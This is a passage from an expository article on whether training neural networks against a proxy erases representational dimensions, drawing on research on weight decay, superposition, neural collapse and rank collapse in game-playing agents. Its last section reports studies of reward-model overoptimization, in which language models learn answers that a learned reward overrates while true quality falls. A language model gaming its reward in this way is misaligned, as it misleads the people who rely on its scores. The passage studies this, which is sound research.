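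The theorem does not specify which directions survive, but the argument suggests that directions the proxy does not measure will fade. If the weights are a mixture of recent updates, a direction lasts only as long as new updates keep rebuilding it, and updates that optimise the proxy do not rebuild these directions.

Galanti and colleagues tested their predictions on networks that classify small photographs, varying the batch size, learning rate and weight decay one at a time. The average rank of the weight matrices changed as predicted, and without weight decay the batch size made little difference. The formula supports the mechanism but is too loose to predict how many dimensions a network will keep. For a network 10,000 neurons wide, with settings the researchers used, it allows a rank of about 7,100 even at an error of 30%.

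Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove a much tighter result for networks that use *ReLU*, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. After enough training with SGD and weight decay, each weight matrix is approximately rank two. In their experiments too, the low rank appeared only with weight decay. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), which studies networks that predict numbers instead of classes, reports low-rank structure with *λ* at 0.005 but not at 0.0005 or below. It also reports that too much weight decay hinders learning. When the targets varied along only a few dimensions, the trained networks captured only that many. This fits the premise that what a network keeps depends on what its proxy requires.

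These results are mostly about weights, but the collapse claim is about activations. A weight matrix of rank 5 confines its immediate output to five dimensions, but a ReLU can spread that output over more, and many networks have shortcut connections that let content bypass a layer. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) offers more direct evidence. With weight decay, the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer formed blocks whose activations rose and fell together, a redundancy that lowers effective rank. Such blocks were very rare without weight decay.

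Depth can also favour low rank. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) study a simplified linear classifier trained without any penalty. They argue that low-rank matrices pass on large values more efficiently when a network multiplies many of them together. For example, with the same total of squared weights, each of four layers can either double a signal along one direction or leave signals unchanged along four directions. Doubling at every layer multiplies the one signal by 16, while the alternative gives four signals of their original size. Large outputs reduce a classifier's loss because they make its correct answers more confident. However, Garrod and colleagues find that widening a randomly initialised network pushes training towards higher rank. The experiments in which weight decay was necessary used nonlinear networks, where the effect of depth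 alone may be weaker.

### Limited width

A network may have too few dimensions for everything it could usefully represent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study which features it then keeps. Their network compresses *n* features into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and tries to reconstruct the features. Each feature *i* has an importance *I*ᵢ, the weight its reconstruction error has in the loss, and a vector *W*ᵢ that represents it. For a linear network, the loss is roughly

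Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference between features whose vectors overlap. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature was 30% less important than the one before. The linear network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen.

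A network with a ReLU at its output can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. The features can share dimensions because those that are seldom active together seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement *superposition*. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented two features when all five were always active, four when each was zero 80% of the time, and all five when each was zero 90% of the time.

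A network with one dimension for two features can represent only the first feature, or represent both with opposite signs along the same line. Sharing the dimension lets the network reconstruct either feature perfectly when it occurs alone but causes errors when both occur. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives a lower loss when each feature is active in fewer than about 16% of inputs. If it is a hundredth as important, the threshold is about 2%. If it has no importance, sharing is never better, because dropping the feature does not increase the loss.

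The best arrangement therefore leaves out an unmeasured feature if it would have to share a dimension with one that the proxy rewards. If there are spare dimensions, as in the worked example, the feature can stay without raising the loss. Even features that matter can be lost when width is limited. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance and finds that, depending on the width and the data, the arrangement with the lowest loss may still leave some unrepresented. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments on adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs designed to mislead it. The training increased the number of features when tasks were simple and capacity was ample, and reduced it when tasks were complex or capacity was restricted.

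Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Their networks also start from random weights and train on a single objective, whereas a language model in post-training already represents many features. The best arrangement for the new proxy might drop some of those features, but a short training run may not get close to that arrangement.

### Features that a network never learns

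A network can fail to learn a useful feature because another feature made it unnecessary. Classifiers usually train on *cross-entropy*, a loss that penalises giving the correct class a low probability. With two classes, the gradient from one example is proportional to 1/(1 + *e*^*z*), where *z* measures how strongly the network favours the correct class. This factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.007 when *z* is 5.

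Suppose most of the cats in the training photographs lie on sofas, and a network learns to recognise sofas first. It soon classifies those photographs correctly, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning, and the network may never learn what a cat's ears look like. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation* and analysed how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

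*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and a network trained on the new points used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor weight decay changed this. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs led it to use both coordinates again. The paper also proves that, for a very wide network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

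Gradient starvation stops a network from learning some useful features, so earlier copies of the network would lack them too. A starved feature differs from an unmeasured one because it helps predict the label. Combined with weight decay, starvation might still contribute to the loss of features the network has already learned. A learned feature needs continuing updates to offset the decay, and those updates would stop once another feature had reduced the gradients to almost nothing. The proof does not cover this case.

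### The information-bottleneck dispute

If the *information-bottleneck* theory of deep learning were right, networks would lose unmeasured directions even without weight decay or a shortage of width. The theory concerns *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. An ideal representation *T* of an input *X* would retain what helps to predict the label *Y* and little else. Formally, it would minimise

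*I*(*X*;*T*) − *β* *I*(*T*;*Y*),

where *I* is mutual information and *β* sets how much prediction counts against compression.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that ordinary training brings networks close to this ideal. They trained small networks to give yes-or-no answers about patterns of 12 binary inputs, with no explicit penalty on the weights. They estimated mutual information by dividing each neuron's range of activations into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase.

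Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of SGD. Early in training, different batches produce similar changes to the weights. Later, the differences between these changes outweigh what they have in common, and the weights move randomly among values that keep the error low. They argued that this random movement removes information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label.

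In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and traced the result to the activation function. The original networks used *tanh*, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, the layers' information about the input rose throughout training.

Saxe and colleagues explain the difference with a single neuron. While its incoming weight is small, its activations spread over many bins. As the weight grows, tanh pushes nearly all activations towards −1 or 1, where they fall into the two outermost bins, and the estimated information drops to about 1 bit. The activations within a bin still differ, and the network itself does no binning. Without noise, the true mutual information between a continuous input and the neuron's activation would generally be infinite whether the weight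 is small or large. They also trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of SGD, and found similar compression.

One of their experiments nevertheless provides evidence for a narrower kind of loss. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not. The hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the input as a whole increased. Measuring only total information can therefore miss a selective loss. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. A likely reason is that irrelevant inputs add error when they affect the prediction. However, the information calculation assumes a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer, which the actual network did not have.

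Researchers continued to dispute how to measure information. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a published response to Saxe and colleagues accused them of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the theory, cites several studies that observed compression in ReLU networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. It finds that binning actually measures how tightly representations of examples from the same class cluster together. Tighter clusters have less variance along the directions that distinguish members of a class, so this finding is closer to dimension loss than the original theory was.

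Recent work has not settled the matter. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists studies with and without a compression phase, including one that found compression with ReLU when the input contained irrelevant information. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) accept that the standard measure shows no compression with ReLU and propose a new one based on *synergy*, the information that inputs provide only in combination. Their measure falls during training with all five activation functions they tried, while the standard one falls only with tanh. But their measure gives a single value for how the inputs jointly determine the whole network's predictions, so a decline in it does not show that any layer has lost a direction.

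### When to expect dimension loss

Weight decay erases a direction only if the proxy depends on it little or not at all. Suppose the loss in the worked example also includes a small term, with coefficient *ε*, that penalises the difference between the second activation and *x*₂. The weight *w* then settles at *ε*/(*ε* + *λ*) instead of falling to zero. With *λ* at 0.01 and the same noise as before, a linear probe could eventually recover 96% of *x*₂'s variance if *ε* is also 0.01, and 45% if *ε* is only 0.001. An objective that depends slightly on very many features, as predicting varied text does, should therefore preserve many more directions than one that depends on a few.

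The amount of training matters as much as the strength of the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a *λ* of 0.0005, the formula from Galanti and colleagues shrinks an unrewarded weight by one part in 10,000 at each step, so 10,000 steps leave 37% of it and 50,000 leave less than 1%. Fine-tuning a large language model uses far smaller steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 in AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, each step removes one part in a million, so 10,000 steps leave 99% of the weight. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of any substantial dimension loss during post-training at such settings. Interference is a better candidate because it can act much faster, but it occurs only if the new proxy uses directions that already encode something else.

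The size of the starting weights also matters. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) contrasts two kinds of learning. Networks that start with large weights learn mostly by adjusting their final layer. The weights that produce the representation hardly move in this *lazy* regime, so unmeasured directions should survive. Networks that start with small weights develop representations tailored to the task, and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) lists low rank among the typical results of this *rich* regime. A network trained this way may have few dimensions because the others never grew, rather than because it lost them.

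Some penalties protect unmeasured directions. If the penalty in the worked example applied to the distance from the starting weights instead of from zero, *w* would stay at 1. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning gives weaker protection because it applies to the probabilities of a model's answers, not to its weights. It discourages the loss of a direction only if losing it would change the model's answers to the training prompts.

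## Evidence from image classifiers and game-playing agents

Image classifiers are likely to lose representational dimensions during training. Researchers usually train them from random weights, with weight decay, for many passes over the same photographs, and the training objective depends only on the class of each image. Game-playing agents can also lose dimensions during training, but probably for a different reason.

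### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a classifier gets almost every training image right. The cross-entropy loss can still fall at that point, because it decreases as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class. They trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image datasets and examined the last hidden layer, from which a final linear layer computes a score for each class.

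Papyan and colleagues describe a pattern in image classifiers that they call *neural collapse*. As training continued, the activations for training images of the same class converged towards a single point, the class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their overall average, with equal angles between them. The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean, so in effect the network chose the class with the nearest mean.

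Two class means lie at opposite ends of a line, three at the corners of a triangle and four at the corners of a tetrahedron. In general, *C* class means span *C* − 1 dimensions, because their deviations from the overall average add up to zero and the last deviation therefore follows from the others. If the layer has 512 activations and the network has learned ten equally common classes, the training images vary equally along nine directions once the collapse is complete, and not at all along the other 503. The effective rank and the participation ratio are both 9.

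The cat-and-dog classifier would keep only one dimension, and no probe could separate indoor cats from outdoor cats in the training photographs. With 1,000 classes, 999 dimensions would remain. If most of the variance had previously been in a few hundred directions, the effective rank would rise, even though the network had erased every difference between images of the same class.

Neural collapse need not harm a network used only to recognise the classes. Papyan and colleagues report that accuracy on new images, and resistance to small image changes designed to cause errors, tended to improve as the collapse progressed. Any harm is more likely to appear in tasks that need distinctions within a class.

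### Training images and new images

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that the collapse is mostly confined to the images a network trained on. The ratio of variance within classes to variance between classes often fell close to zero on training images. On images held back from training, it did not become negligible for any combination of network and dataset tested. A classifier can therefore still represent differences between new cats after it has stopped representing differences between the cats in its training set.

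Complete collapse on new images would be very damaging. Suppose a network trained to separate five kinds of animals from five kinds of objects maps every new image to one of two points. A second classifier that tries to identify the kind from those points alone can give only one answer per point, so it will be right at most 20% of the time if the ten kinds are equally common.

Hui and colleagues found a milder version of this in real networks. They trained one network to separate odd from even handwritten digits and another four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal. They saved copies during training and later fine-tuned each to recognise the individual digits or kinds. Copies with more collapse on their training images reached lower accuracy on the new task. The collapse claim predicts this pattern, but the more collapsed copies had presumably also trained for longer, and long training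 might make a network harder to retrain for other reasons.

Neural collapse also depends on repeated training on the same data. Hui and colleagues point out that a network trained for less than one pass through its data will not collapse, and that it can perform as well as networks that do. Developers often train large models on so much text that the models make less than one pass through it.

### Better losses and worse transfer

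Researchers often reuse a classifier's representation for a task it wasn't trained on, which they call *transfer*. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tests how transfer depends on the loss function used in training. It compares nine loss functions, training the same network design on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes eight times with each. The standard one is softmax cross-entropy, which converts a network's class scores into probabilities. Some alternatives discourage extreme scores, while others ignore the length of certain vectors or treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

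Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to recognise categories in eight other collections of images. They also measured

class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

where the distance between two representations is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Class separation is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if they all have representations pointing in the same direction. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

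| Training objective | ImageNet | Class separation | Foods | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout in the last hidden layer | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Score normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
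| Extra penalty on final-layer weights | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Every alternative to softmax cross-entropy except squared error improved ImageNet accuracy by a statistically significant amount, though none by more than 0.9 percentage points. Softmax cross-entropy had the lowest class separation and transferred best to most of the other datasets. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

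The pet breeds are an exception, since five of the eight alternatives did slightly better on them than softmax did. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, whereas none of the 196 car models is. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the final layer on 40,000 ImageNet images, the networks with high class separation relearned the original classes better than the softmax network did. The representations had become more specialised for distinguishing the labelled classes and less useful for other distinctions.

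A second experiment used one objective, cosine softmax, and varied only its *temperature*. Cosine softmax scores each class by the cosine between the image's representation and the class's weights, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in cosine makes one class about 22,000 times as probable as another. At 0.08, the same lead makes it only about 3.5 times as probable, so training has to push the classes much further apart before the network becomes confident.

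| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Foods | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 73.4 | 62.9 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 72.1 | 58.5 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 66.0 | 45.1 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 60.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 53.7 | 25.7 |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.04 improved ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered accuracy on car models by 17.8 points. Raising it to 0.08 did not change ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy on car models fell another 19.4 points. A developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy could not have distinguished the network at 0.04 from the one at 0.08.

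This is some of the best evidence for the collapse claim, but it does not show that a narrower proxy causes more loss. All nine objectives used the same labels, and none measured the ability to recognise car models. They differed in how strongly they drew images of the same class together. Softmax cross-entropy omitted as many features as the other objectives, but networks trained with it preserved more of those features, so how much a network discards does not depend only on which features the proxy omits.

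Accuracy can also rise with almost no change in class separation. Kornblith and colleagues trained some networks on automatically distorted copies of the photographs, a technique called data augmentation. With softmax cross-entropy, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%, the same gain as from the penalty on large scores. Class separation rose only from 0.349 to 0.353, compared with 0.601 under the penalty.

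Class separation is also not a count of dimensions. The spectrum of the class means distinguished the sigmoid networks from the softmax networks, but the singular values of the last hidden layer's activations did not. The sigmoid networks were about four points worse when transferred to car models, so measurements of variation within and between classes followed transfer more closely than the overall spectrum did.

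The loss was also limited to the later layers, since representations in the first two thirds of the network were similar under every objective. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers on each new task, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine objectives, with softmax at 86.2%. Fine-tuning can create new distinctions, so this result does not prove that the relevant ones were already there. But together with the similarity of the earlier layers, it suggests that much of the information lost in the last layer was still available in earlier ones.

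### Which features a classifier suppresses

Photographs contain too many features to list, so Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made their own images. Each showed one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained networks to name the shape, the texture or the colour, using seven of the ten values, and kept the three features unrelated. They then trained linear probes to read all three features from the networks' upper layers.

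Probes identified colour perfectly from the convolutional layers of an untrained AlexNet network, and identified shape and texture at rates well above chance, which was one in seven. Training made the feature in the label easier to identify, unless the probe was already perfect. It made the other two features harder to identify, but probes still did so at rates above chance.

Networks trained to name colours lost some information about shape, and networks trained to name shapes lost some information about colour. The design, training procedure and kind of image were the same, so the choice of label must explain which feature each network kept. This is direct evidence that the objective matters, but the loss was partial. The lost information was also something the random initial weights had happened to pass on, not an ability that the network had learned and used.

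A feature can also fade when it does predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen made datasets in which shape and colour each identified the class perfectly. The networks mainly learned colour, and in two AlexNet layers shape became harder to decode than before training. When one feature determined the label and another was only correlated with the label, the correlated feature usually faded or stayed the same. How much it faded hardly depended on the strength of the correlation until the correlation was very high.

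This resembles gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the training signal for learning another. In a test without images, Hermann and Lampinen gave networks 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs contained an easy feature that a linear layer could compute, and the other half contained a difficult one that required combining inputs nonlinearly. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time. Once the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the networks relied more on the easy one, although it was less accurate.

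When the networks did not use the difficult feature, neither linear nor nonlinear probes could recover it well. Probes could still recover individual inputs with about 80% accuracy, even when those inputs came from a half whose feature did not predict the label. The networks had kept some of the information needed to compute the difficult feature but had not computed it.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) followed up this work with a similar set of images. It reports that networks represent features more strongly if they are simpler or were learned earlier, even when the networks have learned all the features equally well. A feature with little variance may therefore be one that the network learned late but still uses.

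### Reducing the collapse on purpose

If collapse causes poor transfer, preventing it should improve transfer. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested this in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, using networks trained to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They split each network into an encoder, whose representation they used for transfer, and a projector between the encoder and the final classifier. They encouraged collapse in the projector by fixing its weights in the symmetrical arrangement that neural collapse produces.

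To discourage collapse in the encoder, they added a term to the loss that penalises representations that lie close together. The term uses the logarithm of the distance between each image's representation and the nearest other one in the batch, so the penalty would be very large if two images of the same class had almost identical representations. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

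The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained by this method. The collapse measure is the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, so higher values mean less collapse. Transfer error is averaged over eight other image datasets.

| Network | Collapse measure, ordinary | Collapse measure, encoder | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
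| VGG17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7% | 52.6% |

Transfer improved considerably in VGG17 and a little in ResNet18. In ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, transfer hardly changed even though the collapse measure more than doubled, which indicates less collapse. Reducing collapse was therefore not enough to improve transfer in every kind of network.

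Even the result for VGG17 has more than one possible explanation. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalisation but used the rest of their method, transfer error was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's 49.5%, even though the encoder was less collapsed than the ordinary network's, with a collapse measure of 1.40. The change of normalisation seems to account for much of the improvement, and it may have helped transfer in ways unrelated to collapse. They do report that the penalty on close representations helped when they compared otherwise identical networks with and without it, and that it tended to raise the rank of the encoder's representation.

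In each network, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder and worse for transfer. In VGG17, its transfer error was 66.4%, against 41.9% for the encoder. But the projector was better at recognising images from unfamiliar classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of images from familiar classes, it wrongly accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 88% for the encoder. Tight clusters leave more empty space in which an unfamiliar image can stand out. The training loss did not reward this ability, so collapse can help with some tasks outside the proxy and harm others.

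### Falling rank in value-based agents

Some game-playing agents choose actions with a *value network*, which estimates the total future reward that each action will bring. The agent cannot look up the correct values, so a method called Q-learning builds a target from the network's own earlier estimates:

target = reward now + *γ* × highest estimated value in the next state,

where *γ* is slightly less than 1 and gives less weight to later rewards. Training a network towards its own earlier estimates in this way is called *bootstrapping*. As the estimates change, so do the targets.

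Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured what they call the effective rank of value networks' last hidden layer during training. This is the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up 99% of the total. They tested agents on Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. Some agents learned from a fixed set of recorded play, and others collected new experience as they learned.

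When agents learned from recorded play, the rank fell after an initial period in every kind of environment. In the Atari games, the networks often ended up using only 20 to 100 of the 512 available dimensions. Performance generally declined as the rank fell. Four times as much recorded play did not prevent the fall. Agents that collected their own experience lost rank sooner and played worse when they made more training updates for each new step in the game.

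On the small grids, Kumar and colleagues could calculate the correct values exactly. They fitted a linear layer to reproduce those values from the network's features, and its error rose steadily as the rank collapsed. In the Atari game Seaquest, where they did not know the correct values, the network became worse at matching its own training targets.

That last result makes it hard to treat this as a Goodhart failure, because neither possible proxy improved. The training loss got worse, and the agents' game scores stalled or fell. The agents were failing at the task they were trained on, and a developer watching the metric would have noticed.

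### Bootstrapping as a rival cause

Bootstrapped targets are a more likely cause of the collapse than the narrowness of the reward. Kumar and colleagues trained value networks to evaluate a fixed policy, using either bootstrapped targets or the total rewards that the agent went on to receive. The rank fell only with the bootstrapped targets. On the grids, it also stayed much higher when they trained a network directly on the correct values. These values depend on the same reward, so if a narrow reward were enough to cause the collapse, the rank should have fallen there too.

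They also tested whether the rank fell because training on one set of targets after another had degraded the network's weights. They reset the weights to new random values each time the targets changed, and the rank still fell. The targets must therefore have carried the problem from one round to the next.

A simplified model explains how this can happen. Each round of training reproduces some patterns in the targets better than others, and the result becomes part of the next round's targets. Suppose a full round passes on a fraction *s* of a given pattern. After *k* rounds, the pattern's total weight is

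1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*^(*k*−1) = (1 − *s*^*k*) / (1 − *s*).

If one pattern has *s* = 0.9 and another has *s* = 0.1, both have a weight of 1 after one round. After ten rounds, the weights are about 6.5 and 1.1, and in the long run they approach 10 and 1.1. The first pattern comes to dominate, so the rank falls even though the second pattern's weight has not shrunk. This calculation does not depend on how many features the reward leaves out.

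Kumar and colleagues report that penalising the features' singular values to control the loss of rank improved performance on Atari games when agents learned from recorded play. This supports the idea that the loss of rank does some harm, whatever causes it.

### Rank and performance in later work

Later research weakened the evidence for a link between rank and performance. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) examined the link in agents that learn from recorded play, across several sets of tasks and a wide range of training settings. It reports a direct relation only in restricted conditions, which disappeared when the researchers varied the settings more widely. A correlation within a narrow range can arise because another setting affects both quantities. For instance, a poorly chosen learning rate might lower both rank and score. The researchers also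 conclude that bootstrapping alone does not explain the collapse in rank, so the experiments by Kumar and colleagues do not settle what causes it.

*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) extended the question to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the agent's policy directly instead of choosing actions from estimated values. PPO agents also lost rank, and they lost more of it when the data and targets shifted more during training. The representation deteriorated gradually until the agent's performance collapsed. The paper reports a causal connection between representation and performance that holds mainly around the point of collapse and not necessarily throughout training.

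PPO keeps training stable by restricting how far an update can change the probabilities of actions in the state being trained on. This works well if different states have clearly different representations. Suppose that two states have representations pointing in the same direction, with the second three times as long as the first. An update to the final layer that changes the first state's action score by 0.1 will then change the second state's by 0.3. If the representations had been perpendicular, the second score would not have changed. In a collapsed network, an update that looks small in one state can therefore cause large changes in others that PPO's limit no longer prevents.

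The paper adds a loss term that discourages large changes in the network's features during an update. This term reduced the collapse in performance, as did several other ways of stabilising the representation. However, penalising feature changes also makes training steadier in general, so the improvement does not show that the agents needed any particular direction they would otherwise have lost.

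### Separating narrow rewards from moving targets

Classifiers and agents seem to lose dimensions for different reasons. A classifier's labels stay the same throughout training, so bootstrapping cannot explain why Hermann and Lampinen's networks suppressed colour when they learned to name shapes. Kumar and colleagues compared agents trained on the same reward and found that the rank fell or stayed high depending on how the targets were built, so a narrow reward is not enough on its own to cause the overall collapse. It could still cause a smaller, selective loss, because a network could keep a high rank while erasing one property that the reward ignores.

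An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the reward and the targets independently. In a grid containing objects of different colours and shapes, one reward would depend only on the colour of the objects an agent collects, and the other on both colour and shape. Researchers would train value networks on each reward, once with bootstrapped targets and once with observed totals. All four groups should learn from the same recorded play, because agents that collected their own experience would visit different states under different rewards.

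If the narrow reward is the cause, probes should find that networks lose information about shape under the colour-only reward with both kinds of target, but keep it when the reward depends on shape. If bootstrapping is the cause, the overall rank should fall under both rewards, but only with bootstrapped targets. If both are causes, the colour-only networks with bootstrapped targets should lose the most information about shape. To test whether this loss had harmed an ability that the first reward never measured, the researchers could then freeze the representations and train a new final layer to predict the value of collecting particular shapes.

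## Abilities that decline when language models are trained on a proxy

A language model already has many abilities when post-training starts, so training it on a proxy that ignores most of them could do more damage than it would to a network that starts from random weights. Researchers can look for damage without examining activations by comparing the model's answers before and after training. Worse answers may mean that the model has lost an ability, that it has only picked up a bad habit, or that the test is flawed.

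### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because asking people to rate answers at every stage of training would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score both answers in 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and recorded the gold model's scores for those answers.

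They measured optimisation pressure by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. Setting the starting model's average gold score to zero, they found that two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

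In both formulas, *α* sets the initial gain and *β* sets how quickly it wears off, but their values differ between the two methods. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero when *d* is twice as large. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.25, for example, the score would peak with about 150 answers to choose from and return to zero with about 24 million. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero when *d* is about 2.7 times as large.

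Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller *β*, so the gold score declined later and more gently. Proxy models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

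The gold model is a substitute for human judges, who sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. The experiment leaves out this gap between what people approve of and what they want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. The results show how a learned proxy's scores diverge from those of the model that labelled its data, but the curve for human judgement could peak at a different point.

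Not every flawed proxy causes answer quality to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

### Newer measurements

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to reference answers as the gold measure. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

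Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Suppose the gold scores of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *N* random answers then scores about *σ*√(2 log *N*) above average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly log *N*. A divergence of *K* therefore allows a gain of at most *σ*√(2*K*). The data also limit the gain. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about the rest, so no method can do better than find the best of those 2*M*. Under both limits, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller.

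To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on *M* comparisons, where *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while growth in proportion to *M* explained 57.1%. Log *M* alone did almost as well, at 99.0%, but was measurably worse for the larger proxies. Both versions imply steeply diminishing returns, since the square root of log *M* rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiments used best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they do not show that the same law holds for human preferences or for a model whose weights change.

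Developers often collect new judgements during training and use them to update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into *k* such rounds raises the final gold score by *βd* log *k*. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that updating can also reinforce the reward model's errors, because the language model's own answers become the reward model's training data. Once the language model has found answers that the reward model overrates, those answers fill the new data. In small-scale experiments, retraining was particularly likely to reinforce errors when the reward model was too simple to represent the true goal.

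### Rubrics and what they leave out

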